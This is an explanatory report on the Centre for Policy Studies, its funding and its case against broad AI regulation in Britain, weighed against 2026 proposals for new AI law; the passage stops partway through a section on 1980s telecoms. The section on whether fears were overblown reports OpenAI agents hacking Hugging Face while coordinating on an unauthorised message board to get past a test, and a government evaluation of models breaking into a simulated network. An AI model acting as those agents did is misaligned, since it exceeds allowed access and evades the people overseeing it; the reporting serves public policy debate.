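# The Centre for Policy Studies and AI regulation in Britain

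## What the Centre for Policy Studies is, and the British AI rules it argues about

The Centre for Policy Studies (CPS) is a centre-right think tank in London. It publishes research and proposals in favour of free markets, low taxes and a smaller state, and has long-standing ties to the Conservative Party. The Conservative politicians Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded it in 1974, five years before Thatcher became prime minister.

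Artificial intelligence is a minor subject for the CPS. In its main paper on AI, written in October 2023, Matthew Feeney argued against broad regulation. By then the British government had decided to rely on existing regulators rather than pass a general AI law, so the CPS was mostly defending government policy.

### Founding and purpose

The Conservatives lost office in early 1974. Joseph and Thatcher had both sat in the outgoing cabinet, and they came to believe that their party had accepted the wrong economic policy for decades. Since the 1940s, governments of both parties had used public spending and taxation to keep people in work, owned large industries and bargained with trade unions over pay. Historians call this the post-war consensus. The founders of the CPS wanted to replace it with markets, private ownership and a state that did less.

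The founding meeting took place at the House of Commons on 12 June 1974, according to DeSmog's *How the Neoliberal Dream Became the Reality of Thatcherism* (2014). Joseph and Thatcher met with Alfred Sherman, a writer and adviser to Joseph, and Nigel Vinson, an industrialist and trustee of the Institute of Economic Affairs, an older free-market think tank. Eight days later the CPS became a limited company. The archive catalogue in AIM25's *Centre for Policy Studies* lists Joseph, Thatcher and Vinson as its directors, while ConservativeHome's *CPS Key staff* (2009) gives Sherman as the first director. Both can be right, because the three were directors in company law and Sherman headed the organisation's staff.

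Joseph admired the West German economy and at first thought of naming the CPS after Ludwig Erhard, the minister behind the country's post-war recovery, before settling on a blander name. Turner (2012), in *Centre for Policy Studies*, says its aim was to "convert the Tory Party" to economic liberalism, the view that markets and not governments should settle most questions of price, production and ownership. Joseph also believed that families and social institutions protect people against an overbearing state, and ConservativeHome describes this belief as part of the CPS's outlook, alongside its economics. Many of the policies of Thatcher's governments after 1979 originated in this circle.

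### Who runs it now

Liam Halligan, an economist and *Sunday Telegraph* columnist, became director of the CPS in September 2026. He replaced Robert Colvile, who had run it since 2017. The Spectator's *Liam Halligan to run Thatcher's think tank* (2026) reported the change when it became public in July. Colvile still works at the CPS part-time, on small businesses and entrepreneurship.

Days before starting, Halligan (2026) set out his aims for the CPS in *We have to get out of this high-debt, high-tax, low-growth doom loop*. He wanted to push British policy towards "dynamic, low-regulation, growth-oriented measures". Specifically, he called for control of welfare spending, cuts in borrowing before any cuts in tax, cheaper energy, easier planning permission and more vocational training. He did not mention AI, but a general preference for less regulation is relevant to it.

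The chairman is Michael Spencer, a businessman, Conservative donor and member of the House of Lords. He followed Lord Saatchi, a former chairman of the Conservative Party. DeSmog's *Centre for Policy Studies*, a profile by a news outlet that campaigns on climate change, lists the board as of January 2024. The deputy chairman was Graham Brady, who had led the committee of backbench Conservative MPs. Other members included the party's treasurer, a former party chairman and Fraser Nelson, then editor of *The Spectator*.

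The CPS also owns CapX, a comment site it founded in 2014 to argue for what it calls popular capitalism. CapX publishes outside writers as well as CPS staff, and its articles express their authors' views, not official CPS positions. Much of what the CPS and CapX have published on AI is comment of this kind.

The Centre has published little formal work on AI. Smart Thinking's profile, *Centre for Policy Studies*, lists "tech and innovation" as one of the organisation's core areas, alongside tax, housing, education and energy. Of the fifteen reports on that page, one is about political bias in AI language models, one about deepfakes in elections and one about regulating new technologies in general. The rest are mainly about tax, housing, energy, migration and the public finances.

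### What a British think tank does

The *FAQs* of Who Funds You?, a project that grades think tanks on financial openness, define a think tank as an organisation that works mainly to influence public policy through original research and expert analysis. Think tank staff pick a problem, write a paper with recommendations and try to get ministers, MPs, civil servants and journalists to take them up. They hold private meetings and public events, give evidence to parliamentary committees and write for newspapers. Some think tanks are charities, some belong to universities and some, including the CPS, are companies.

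A think tank differs from a party body such as the Conservative Research Department, which belongs to the party, briefs its politicians and helps to prepare its programme. A think tank answers to its own board, so its staff may criticise a Conservative government as freely as a Labour one. It has no vote on party policy, and ministers may ignore everything it publishes.

The CPS is formally separate from the Conservative Party, but the same people are often involved in both. ConservativeHome described the CPS in 2009 as very close to the party and yet entirely independent in its operations. openDemocracy's *Who Funds You?* (2023) was more critical, describing a body run by party donors, Conservative politicians and people from policy and the media. Neither description shows that the party directs what the CPS publishes, but the overlap makes it hard to tell who had an idea first when a Conservative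 minister and a CPS author agree.

### Who pays for it

The CPS has named some of its funders but has not published a full account of its income. Transparify, which rated think tanks on how much they disclosed about their donors, placed the CPS among the four least open in Britain in 2016 and rated it "highly opaque". Transparify's *Think Tanks in the UK 2017* (2017) repeated the judgement and gave the CPS zero stars, the score for a website with no relevant or current information on funding. Seventeen of the 27 British think tanks in that report earned four or five stars, so disclosure was normal in the field.

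Transparify also pointed out that the CPS had argued in a 2015 report that charities must state who funds them. A charity helps to fund the CPS, which weakens any reply that the CPS is not itself a charity and does not get a charity's tax reliefs. Max Colbert (2025), writing for the Good Law Project, a campaigning legal group, found in *A good cause?* that CPS directors had set up this charity, the Institute for Policy Research, in 1982 to attract charitable donations. Since 2008 the institute has given more than £7 million to groups on the right, about half of it to the CPS.

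Who Funds You? grades the CPS's openness about its funding on a scale where A is the most open. It gave the CPS an E in 2019 and 2022, then raised the grade to D in 2023 because the CPS had named some funders. A D still means that the assessors saw little sign of a systematic commitment to disclosure. An undated list in *Right-Wing Watch*, from the left-wing news site Left Foot Forward, also shows the CPS at D. Who Funds You? has audited only selectively since 2024 for lack of money, so a grade now in circulation may be based on old evidence.

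Company accounts show that the CPS had an income of about £2.15 million in the year to September 2022. DeSmog found that CPS directors had donated £1 million of it, or 47 per cent. The grants from the Institute for Policy Research averaged roughly £200,000 a year over the period Colbert studied. CapX began with sponsorship from the Templeton Foundation in the United States and the Rising Tide Foundation in Switzerland, according to openDemocracy. Tobacco Tactics' *Centre for Policy Studies* cites industry documents that show several past donations from tobacco companies.

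These accounts list no donations from technology companies. The disclosure is too patchy to prove that none was ever made, and the tobacco money came to light through the donors' papers, not through the CPS. But there is no evidence that AI firms paid for the CPS's views on AI. The record does show that the CPS depends heavily on wealthy individuals who sit on its board, several of them Conservative donors.

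### The policy the CPS was responding to

In July 2022 Boris Johnson's government published a policy paper, *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI*. The European Union was then negotiating a single AI law that would sort systems into risk classes and set duties for each. British ministers preferred to write a short set of principles and leave existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The ministers argued that an AI system's risk depends on what people use it for, and that a regulator of medicines or banks already knows its field.

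Rishi Sunak's government developed the idea in a white paper, a formal statement of policy, in March 2023. It reduced the six principles of the earlier paper to five:

- Safety, security and robustness: a system should work reliably, and those responsible should manage its risks throughout its life.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to learn when and how an organisation uses AI, in as much detail as the risk warrants.
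- Fairness: a system should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or distort a market.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision.

These principles are not law, and they are meant to reach firms through existing regulators. For example, if a bank wants to use AI to decide on loans, the government supplies only the principle of fairness. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how banks treat their customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, then work out what fairness means for a lending model under their existing rules. They can publish guidance, separately or together. The bank follows it by checking whether the model turns down some groups of applicants without good reason, keeping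 records, putting someone in charge and giving people a way to appeal.

If the bank does none of this, a regulator can investigate and impose a penalty, but only for breaking an existing law or rule, not for breaching the fairness principle itself. The white paper also gave central government a supporting role, which was to watch for risks that fell between regulators, help firms that had to deal with several of them and report on whether the system worked. Ministers chose not to start with a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles, but said they might add one later.

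This is use-based regulation, in which the rules apply mainly to what a system does in lending, hiring or medicine. The bank in the example is the deployer, the business that uses the system, and the company that built the model is the developer. Some existing law also applies to developers, such as data protection law when a company trains a model on personal information. But the white paper gave no regulator the general task of supervising how companies build powerful models.

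### From Bletchley Park to Burnham

That gap drew more attention as general-purpose models improved. In November 2023, within weeks of Feeney's paper, Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration accepting that such models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute to test them. The institute could examine models and publish its findings, but it had no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

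Sunak's government kept the 2023 framework. In February 2024 it asked the main regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April, and it again put off any new legal duty. But it accepted that the most capable models might eventually need binding rules.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its programme for Parliament, the new government repeated the intention but named no AI bill. The promise was narrower than the European law because it covered only those few developers and would have left the regulators' work on everyday uses of AI largely as it was.

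In May 2026 the Labour government proposed taking powers to create regulatory sandboxes, schemes in which firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Labour had campaigned on a law on frontier models that would add new duties, whereas sandboxes loosen existing rules for a limited trial. A government could have both.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 and inherited the sandbox proposal and the 2024 promise. In late 2026 Britain still has no general AI act, and the binding rules for frontier developers are not in force. Burnham's ministers therefore govern AI largely through the arrangement the Conservatives set out in 2023, in which existing regulators apply existing law and the AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models.

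## The CPS's case against broad AI regulation

The CPS published its main paper on AI, *Regulating artificial intelligence* (Feeney, 2023), on 12 October 2023, three weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. Feeney disputed the most common fears about AI and considered which kinds of regulation would support safe use and ease public concern without stifling innovation.

The short summaries available give Feeney's thesis and aims but not his detailed recommendations, so much of the supporting argument has to come from the wider free-market case against AI regulation.

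### Matthew Feeney

Feeney was head of tech and innovation at the CPS when he wrote the paper. He had come from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, where he directed the Project on Emerging Technologies. The Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, gives this background on its speaker's page, *Matthew Feeney*, which also lists two philosophy degrees from the University of Reading. Before Cato he was assistant editor of Reason.com, the website of a libertarian magazine, according to his Libertarianism.org biography, *Matthew Feeney*.

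Much of Matthew Feeney's work has been about limiting what the state can do with technology. European Students For Liberty's page on him lists AI, drone surveillance, facial recognition, encryption, searches of electronic devices and immigration surveillance among his subjects. A writer with these interests may distrust a powerful new regulator and want strict limits on how the police use AI.

Feeney later left the CPS and became advocacy manager at Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against state surveillance. His Bluesky profile listed that job in 2025, but he may have moved again, because the group's *Our team* page did not include him in June 2026.

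### The fears Feeney disputed

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Soon afterwards CapX interviewed Feeney for its podcast. The episode, *AI-pocalypse now?*, covered the fear that a superintelligent AI could make humanity obsolete, and the more immediate worries that chatbots would put millions out of work and spread disinformation.

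Feeney's paper that October dealt with similar issues. According to Smart Thinking's summary, it challenged widely cited warnings that AI could upend economies, disrupt democratic institutions and even destroy civilisations.

The CPS was most dismissive of the idea that AI might destroy humanity. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the CPS's announcement of the paper, Coupland (2023) called "sci-fi narratives" about AI's destructive potential popular but overblown.

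A sceptic can defend that view by arguing that several things would have to happen before AI caused human extinction. Developers would have to build systems that outperform people in most fields. Those systems would have to pursue aims that conflict with human interests and gain the means to act on them, and people would have to fail to stop them. In October 2023 the best-known AI systems were chatbots that still made elementary mistakes. The sceptic can conclude that ministers should not impose heavy burdens on a useful technology to prevent a disaster that depends on so many uncertain steps.

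Someone can call a danger overblown and still think that some danger exists. Feeney mentioned risks in his title and made safe use one of his aims.

Free-market economists usually answer fears of mass unemployment by pointing to the history of earlier machines. When a machine takes over a task, the product gets cheaper, and customers spend the savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Some workers lose their jobs and need help finding new ones. But a law that stopped firms from adopting AI would keep people in less productive work, and wages depend on productivity in the long run.

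**Disinformation.** People forged documents and doctored photographs long before AI. The harm comes from how people use a fake, and the law already covers some of the worst uses, such as fraud and defamation. A sceptic would therefore enforce those laws and fill particular gaps before regulating every system that can generate text or images. Before he joined the CPS, Feeney took part in a Federalist Society discussion of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) titled "What, If Anything, Should Policymakers Do?"

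### Why broad rules might cost innovation

If the fears are exaggerated, the benefits of regulation are smaller than its supporters think. The CPS also argues that the costs are larger than they look.

Suppose a general AI law requires every developer to test, document and register its system, and compliance costs each one £200,000 a year. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of £1 billion, but 40 per cent for a start-up with sales of £500,000, which would probably close or move abroad. The law would then protect large companies from new competitors, even if nobody intended that.

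A general law also covers harmless products. If the start-up's software only drafts advertisements, the public gains little from the extra paperwork. Under use-based regulation, the firm and its customers would still have to follow advertising and data protection law, as competitors that don't use AI do. A company that used AI to diagnose cancer would face the much stricter rules for medical devices.

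Free-market writers argue that politicians give too much weight to the harms of new technology and too little to the harms of delay, because the harms of delay are harder to see. A patient harmed by a faulty AI system can complain, and newspapers will report it, but nobody can identify the patient who would have benefited from a system that a company decided not to build.

### What the CPS wanted from ministers

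In 2023 people proposed several quite different ways to regulate AI. The signatories of the open letter wanted to pause the most advanced work. Others wanted governments to license the developers of powerful models. The European Union was finishing its general AI law, while Britain had chosen its pro-innovation approach.

Feeney's thesis is most directly an argument against a pause, because the case for a pause depends heavily on the dangers he thought were exaggerated. It is also an argument against broad laws that treat AI as a hazard in itself. His stated aims are compatible with the British approach, but they leave open how much power or money the existing regulators should have and whether a few frontier AI developers should have extra duties.

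The CPS did not call for AI to go unregulated. Its announcement presented the Bletchley Park summit as a chance for Britain "to take the lead on AI regulation" and to show that it was open to the industries developing the next generation of AI. These goals are compatible if leadership means designing light rules that other countries copy, but they would conflict if other governments expected the leading country to set strict limits on developers.

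### What the CPS and CapX published later

No known CPS paper after 2023 revisits or withdraws Feeney's argument. The CPS's reports on deepfakes and political bias in language models address particular problems rather than whether Britain needs a general AI law.

In January 2024 Feeney chaired a CPS event called "AI in Whitehall". Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the audience that AI and other computer programs could in future replace some civil service jobs, according to the CPS's *The Telegraph reports on minister's comments at CPS event* (2024). Supporters of a smaller state would count that as a saving for taxpayers, but the affected civil servants might see it as the kind of disruption people feared. Burghart was speaking for himself or the government, so his remark is not evidence of a CPS position.

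The CPS remained critical of regulation in general. *The Future of Regulation*, published in April 2024, found that the cost of regulation had risen significantly during the 2010s despite repeated promises. Policy Commons, an online catalogue of research by think tanks and other organisations, lists that paper among ten CPS publications from September 2023 to April 2024. Of the ten, only Feeney's is about AI.

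CapX returned to AI in 2026 with a podcast episode recorded at the Margaret Thatcher Conference in London. The guests were Louis Mosley, who runs the British arm of the American data company Palantir, and Tom Westgarth of Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips. They discussed how Britain could turn its advantages in AI into lasting prosperity.

CapX introduced the episode by claiming that Britain had "stumbled almost accidentally" into one of the best positions to win the AI race. It said that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain, that British AI start-ups raised £7.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that Palantir employs a fifth of its worldwide staff in the country. Both guests work for companies that stand to gain from more spending on AI.

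The discussion was less reassuring about jobs. Mosley said that anyone who claimed to be certain about the effect on employment was lying. CapX also raised the possibility of a "collar flip", in which baristas keep their jobs longer than barristers. This is far from dismissing the fear of job losses, but a podcast discussion does not show that the CPS has changed its mind.

The 2023 paper remains the CPS's fullest known statement on AI regulation, but its author has left the organisation and the models it discusses are long out of date.

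### How the CPS compares with other free-market think tanks

The Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA) made a similar argument in the same month. In October 2023 Sunak warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI, but said his government would not rush to regulate. Matthew Lesh, then the IEA's director of public policy and communications, welcomed the second point in *AI overregulation risks human progress*. He warned that "precautionary overregulation", meaning strict rules adopted before anyone has shown that a technology does harm, could hinder progress and damage foreign investment.

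Lesh was blunter in an article for the newspaper *City A.M.*, which the Institute of Economic Affairs republished in part as *Death by AI*. He accused AI developers and experts of urging politicians to follow their "regulatory diktats" in the name of human survival. He countered their warnings with benefits that people could already see, such as research help for writers and tutoring for students. He also cited a dog whose blood condition ChatGPT had diagnosed after vets missed it.

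The Adam Smith Institute, another free-market think tank in London, has focused on employment. In *These are the droids you're looking for*, Lawson offered what he called an optimistic vision of AI, automation and the future of work.

The CPS's position is not very different from the IEA's. Both think that alarm about AI is excessive and that hasty rules would do damage. They differ mainly in emphasis. Feeney argued that policy should address public concern, and the CPS wanted Britain to lead on AI regulation, whereas the IEA's Lesh put more effort into attacking the people calling for it.

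## The case for new AI law, and where the two sides part

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights rejected the main assumption behind Britain's AI policy, which is that existing laws and regulators can deal with the harm AI does. The committee has twelve members, all MPs or peers, and three are Conservatives. During an inquiry that lasted more than a year, it received over 70 written submissions and questioned academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI.

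The committee wants a general AI law. Other critics of the pro-innovation approach want something narrower, and some of their proposals are compatible with much of what the CPS argued.

### What the critics propose

In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee called the law "patchy and confused". Several laws may apply to the same AI system, but no single body coordinates the regulators who enforce them. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI and none works on AI alone, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators warned the committee that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation. A new AI regulator would also need money and expert staff.

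The committee complained mainly that the law puts most of the responsibility on deployers. The developer can write a contract that makes the deployer pay for any harm, even though the deployer is often the smaller organisation and cannot change how the system works. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm. It also objected in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block a dangerous one.

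The committee's proposed law would sort AI systems by risk. Software for shopping or planning a party would face light duties, while systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to look for and prevent likely harms, with duties that depend on their role. Organisations would have to tell people when AI plays a part in important decisions about them. A single independent regulator would enforce the law.

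The committee would also ban some uses of AI, such as subliminal manipulation. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the ban would also cover developing very powerful systems that risk causing widespread harm, including by escaping human control. In 2024, Labour promised only to place requirements on the developers of such systems. The ban is the least developed part of the plan, because the committee left the list of prohibitions to a public consultation and experts disagree about how to tell in advance whether a system could escape control.

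Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) made a narrower proposal in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The pro-innovation approach had left the development of frontier AI without a regulator, so they proposed creating one for that work alone. It would enforce broad principles and could reinterpret them as the technology changed.

For other problems, Ritchie and colleagues preferred specific remedies. They wanted updated law on discrimination, copyright and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and defences against AI tools that could help someone design a biological weapon. They asked for more technical work on misinformation first. A start-up selling advertising software would have no duties under their frontier regulator, so the CPS's worry about burdens on small firms hardly applies. A free-market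 critic could still object that broad principles give officials a lot of discretion, and that a company may not know what a principle requires until the regulator enforces it.

In *Acceleration is not a strategy*, a paper for the progressive Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), Powell and Jung (2026) accepted that European governments have good reasons to speed up the growth of AI but complained that ministers treat growth as the goal. IPPR had found that 85 per cent of AI applications aimed at general improvements to business processes and 15 per cent at specific problems in particular sectors. In healthcare, developers concentrated on treatment and administration and did little on prevention. Powell and Jung wanted governments to steer AI towards public benefits through their own purchasing, clearer rules on liability and stronger enforcement of competition law.

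Powell and Jung's political argument is that people will accept the risks of AI only if they can see what it is for. They cite a survey in which 34 per cent of people in Britain put AI among the top three risks to humanity, and warn that if the public sees mostly risks, pressure will grow for blunt measures such as bans. The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because spreadsheets are also a general improvement to business processes. A free-market economist would also doubt that officials can pick better uses than customers do.

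### A complaint from the centre-right

Some on the centre-right also thought the government had the wrong priorities. After the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, a ConservativeHome contributor called the summit's focus on existential risk a waste of time. The contributor complained that "sci-fi narratives", the phrase the CPS had used in announcing Feeney's paper a few weeks earlier, had crowded out concerns about unemployment, inequality and worsening conditions at work.

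The contributor wanted regulation to concentrate on these present harms. They did not expect mass unemployment, because the car had created far more work than the carriage trade lost. They also praised Britain for relying on existing regulators instead of a single one that might treat every industry alike. Three years later, the Joint Committee was also concerned about present harms, but decided that Britain needed a single regulator to deal with them.

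### Is existing law enough?

The following hypothetical example is not one the CPS has used. An employer buys an AI tool that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. Four hundred men and 400 women with similar qualifications apply, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 60 of the women. Nobody at the company knows that the tool gives low scores to people with gaps in their work history, which puts the women at a disadvantage because more of them have taken time off to look after children.

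Under the Equality Act 2010, this is probably indirect sex discrimination. That happens when an employer applies the same rule or practice to everyone, the rule or practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, and the employer cannot show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The employer need not have intended harm. A woman whom the tool rejected could take the employer to a tribunal, and the employer could not defend itself by arguing that another company had built the software.

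The woman's claim may succeed even though the employer cannot inspect the model. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court considered a promotion test that older and ethnic minority civil servants failed more often than others, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the claimants did not have to explain why the test put them at a disadvantage. In the hiring case, the model's secrecy may hurt the employer more than the woman, because it is hard to justify a selection method without knowing what it measures.

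The woman would normally have no equality claim against the developer unless it had acted as the employer's agent or knowingly helped the employer to discriminate. The employer could try to recover its losses under its contract with the developer. But if the contract limits the developer's liability to a £5,000 annual fee and the tribunal awards £20,000, the employer must pay the other £15,000 itself. The Joint Committee complained about this transfer of liability.

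Defenders of existing law can point to a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert legal group. The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises the statement's main conclusion, that English law is generally flexible enough to handle disputes over accidental harm from AI. Courts can apply ordinary rules on contract and negligence, and companies can agree in their contracts who bears which risk. The statement is not binding. It does not cover data protection or public authorities' use of AI, and it does not resolve the equality question in the hiring example.

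A free-market reply is that employers already have a reason to be careful because they are liable. An employer can ask the developer for test results broken down by sex, insist on compensation if the tool discriminates, or buy another product. Developers who refuse will lose customers. A large bank can bargain like this, but a firm with twenty staff will usually have to accept the standard terms.

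Another question is why AI should meet a higher standard than a person. If a hiring tool rejected applicants for having an old-fashioned email address, that would be unfair but probably lawful, as it would be if a human recruiter did it.

But the woman in the example has a more basic problem. She sees only a rejection email, so she does not know how many men and women the tool selected, and may not know that AI was involved. Data protection law gives people some safeguards against automated decisions, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights found them unclear in practice and wanted them strengthened. It added that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough to count as meaningful human involvement.

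This problem grows when more employers use the same tool. If 200 employers use it, the rejected applicants may need to bring 200 separate cases, and each tribunal can deal only with the employer in front of it. One test before the tool went on sale might have found the fault.

Existing law is therefore fairly clear about the employer's liability but weak at uncovering the discrimination and correcting it at its source. Parliament could fix both problems for hiring by requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and developers to test for bias, which would still be use-based regulation. A general law may be simpler than many separate ones if every field needs the same two requirements, so the case for it depends on how often the same gaps appear outside hiring. The Joint Committee heard about AI systems that flagged workers for discipline without good reason and profiled prisoners in ways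 that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities.

### Were the fears overblown?

Two pieces of evidence from 2026 are relevant to Feeney's judgement that the popular fears were exaggerated. Both concern systems far more capable than those of 2023.

In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend a total of six days at the company investigating. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

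About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early accounts suggested that only one or two agents were responsible. The agents were looking for a way past a common test of hacking ability. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

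The second piece of evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, which built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to test whether AI models could break into it. The institute reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that these two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed attempt without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The institute had not planted any weaknesses in the network, so the models had to find their own way in. No model had beaten an easier simulation, of a small, poorly defended network, until April.

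GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the test was easier in some ways than a real attack using the public version of the model would be. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

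Together the two cases are strong evidence that AI can do serious harm. The Zero Energy test measured ability under favourable conditions, but the Hugging Face attack hit a real company. Criminals also appear to be using AI more. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

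The claim about human extinction is much larger, and it depends on the long series of steps that sceptics doubt. The OpenAI agents did cooperate to ignore limits that people had set. But they were trying to get past a test, and breaking into a software company takes far less capability than overpowering humanity. The incident makes some of the steps more plausible, but it doesn't show that the rest will follow.

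The AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham of 29 November similarly said that the institute believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that this remained "highly uncertain". According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also told Burnham that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much more capable systems. That undermines the ConservativeHome article's advice to leave such risks to philosophers, because ministers can prepare for a danger without knowing how likely it is.

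The Hugging Face attack also exposes a weakness in use-based regulation. OpenAI's agents were taking a test and no bank or employer had put them to use, so British regulators had no deployer to supervise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety, several of which concern events inside AI companies. Developers have no legal duty to report serious incidents or to give the AI Security Institute access to new models, and no authority has adequate powers to halt a model's deployment.

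A defender of the British approach could reply that hacking is already a crime and that better security is the answer. The stronger reply is that a British law might have made no difference. OpenAI is an American company, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms, which are beyond the reach of British law. Britain could make safety tests a condition of selling AI there, but that would not directly control what a company does in a laboratory in California.

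This is one reason to seek an international agreement, as Burnham is doing through the G20, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough after the attack. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told the business committee later that month that the full range of interventions was still being considered.

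### What does regulation cost?

The most useful estimate for the free-market side comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026) estimated that halving regulatory constraints and training more people in AI skills could together increase the output gains from AI by two thirds. For example, if AI would otherwise raise national output by 3 per cent, the two reforms could increase that gain to 5 per cent.

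The economists used a model of how businesses adopt technology, adjusted to fit the British economy. Adoption is "endogenous", meaning the model calculates how much AI businesses take up instead of fixing the amount in advance. In the paper's wider framework, the benefit depends on how many tasks AI can perform and how much it improves productivity or cuts costs in each. Regulation affects the number of tasks. If AI could draft a legal document but the rules required a qualified lawyer to do it, that task would not count.

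Both quantities are very uncertain. Bellon and colleagues cite studies in which AI could help with 23 to 80 per cent of tasks, and others in which it improved productivity on a task by 15 to 55 per cent. Estimates of its effect on the productivity of a whole economy range from less than 1 per cent to 35 per cent over a decade. An increase of two thirds would be worth far more at the top of that range than at the bottom.

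The result supports the CPS's general belief that regulation can hold back useful technology. It is weaker evidence against a new AI law, because Britain had no general AI act to relax, and the paper's examples of constraints are existing rules, such as professional licensing in healthcare, law and finance, and limits on the use of personal data. The two-thirds figure also includes the benefit of better skills, so it does not isolate the effect of deregulation. Because the figure measures output, it would barely change if a hiring tool wrongly rejected an applicant, particularly if the employer hired someone equally productive.

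Besides recommending fewer rules, the economists listed uncertainty about regulation among the obstacles to AI and wanted the government to give more priority to making the rules clear. Powell and Jung made a similar point from the left, arguing that hospitals and other cautious organisations may adopt AI faster if they know who will be liable when it goes wrong. The business committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it. In these cases a new rule could speed up adoption, although a badly written one would add costs without settling anything.

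Comparisons between countries are also inconclusive. In mid-2025, about 34 per cent of British businesses used AI, against 37 per cent in the European Union and 36 per cent in the United States, according to the surveys used by Bellon and colleagues. The EU's general AI law had not obviously put its businesses behind, but most of the law's duties had not yet taken effect.

The cost would also depend on which law Parliament passed. A regulator for frontier AI alone would put most of the direct burden on a few very large companies. The Joint Committee's plan would reach many more businesses, including small ones that build or use high-risk systems, and its approval process could delay products that turn out to be safe. The committee said the law should not place unjustified burdens on business, and its lighter duties for low-risk systems would help. But a small company making software to diagnose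 cancer or screen job applicants would still have to pay for the checks before it had earned much from the product.

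## How far the CPS has influenced Conservative governments on technology

Conservative ministers have often done what the CPS wanted, but that does not show that the CPS persuaded them. The party and the think tank share an outlook, so they can reach the same policy separately.

If the CPS influenced a policy rather than merely agreeing with it, its proposal should have come before ministers settled on the policy. The policy should also match the proposal in some detail, because a general wish for less regulation is common on the right. The case is stronger if somebody carried the idea from the CPS into government, and if the people who made the decision acknowledged the CPS's work. None of this proves influence, because a politician may praise a paper out of politeness, and if several groups asked for the same change, it is hard to say which of them mattered.

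By these tests, the CPS has a fairly good claim to have influenced Conservative governments on telecoms in the 1980s, a partial claim on online safety and almost none on AI.

### Telecoms in the 1980s

In July 1982 the CPS published *Telecommunications in Britain: Switching Direction*, by Elizabeth Cottrell and Keith Boyfield. The paper urged the government to privatise British Telecom (BT), the state-owned telephone company, and to open the industry to competition, and the government did both. On 19 July the industry secretary, Patrick Jenkin, told MPs that the government planned to sell up to 51 per cent of BT, according to Hansard (1982), the official record of Parliament.

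But the government had done much of its thinking before the paper appeared. A 1981 act had already ended BT's monopoly, and Jenkin had licensed a rival network, Mercury. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *PREM19/876* (2012), an index to one of Thatcher's files as prime minister, lists a Cabinet Office paper of 22 March 1982 on the move to privatisation. By the end of June, officials were briefing Thatcher on the sale and the kind of regulator the industry would need.

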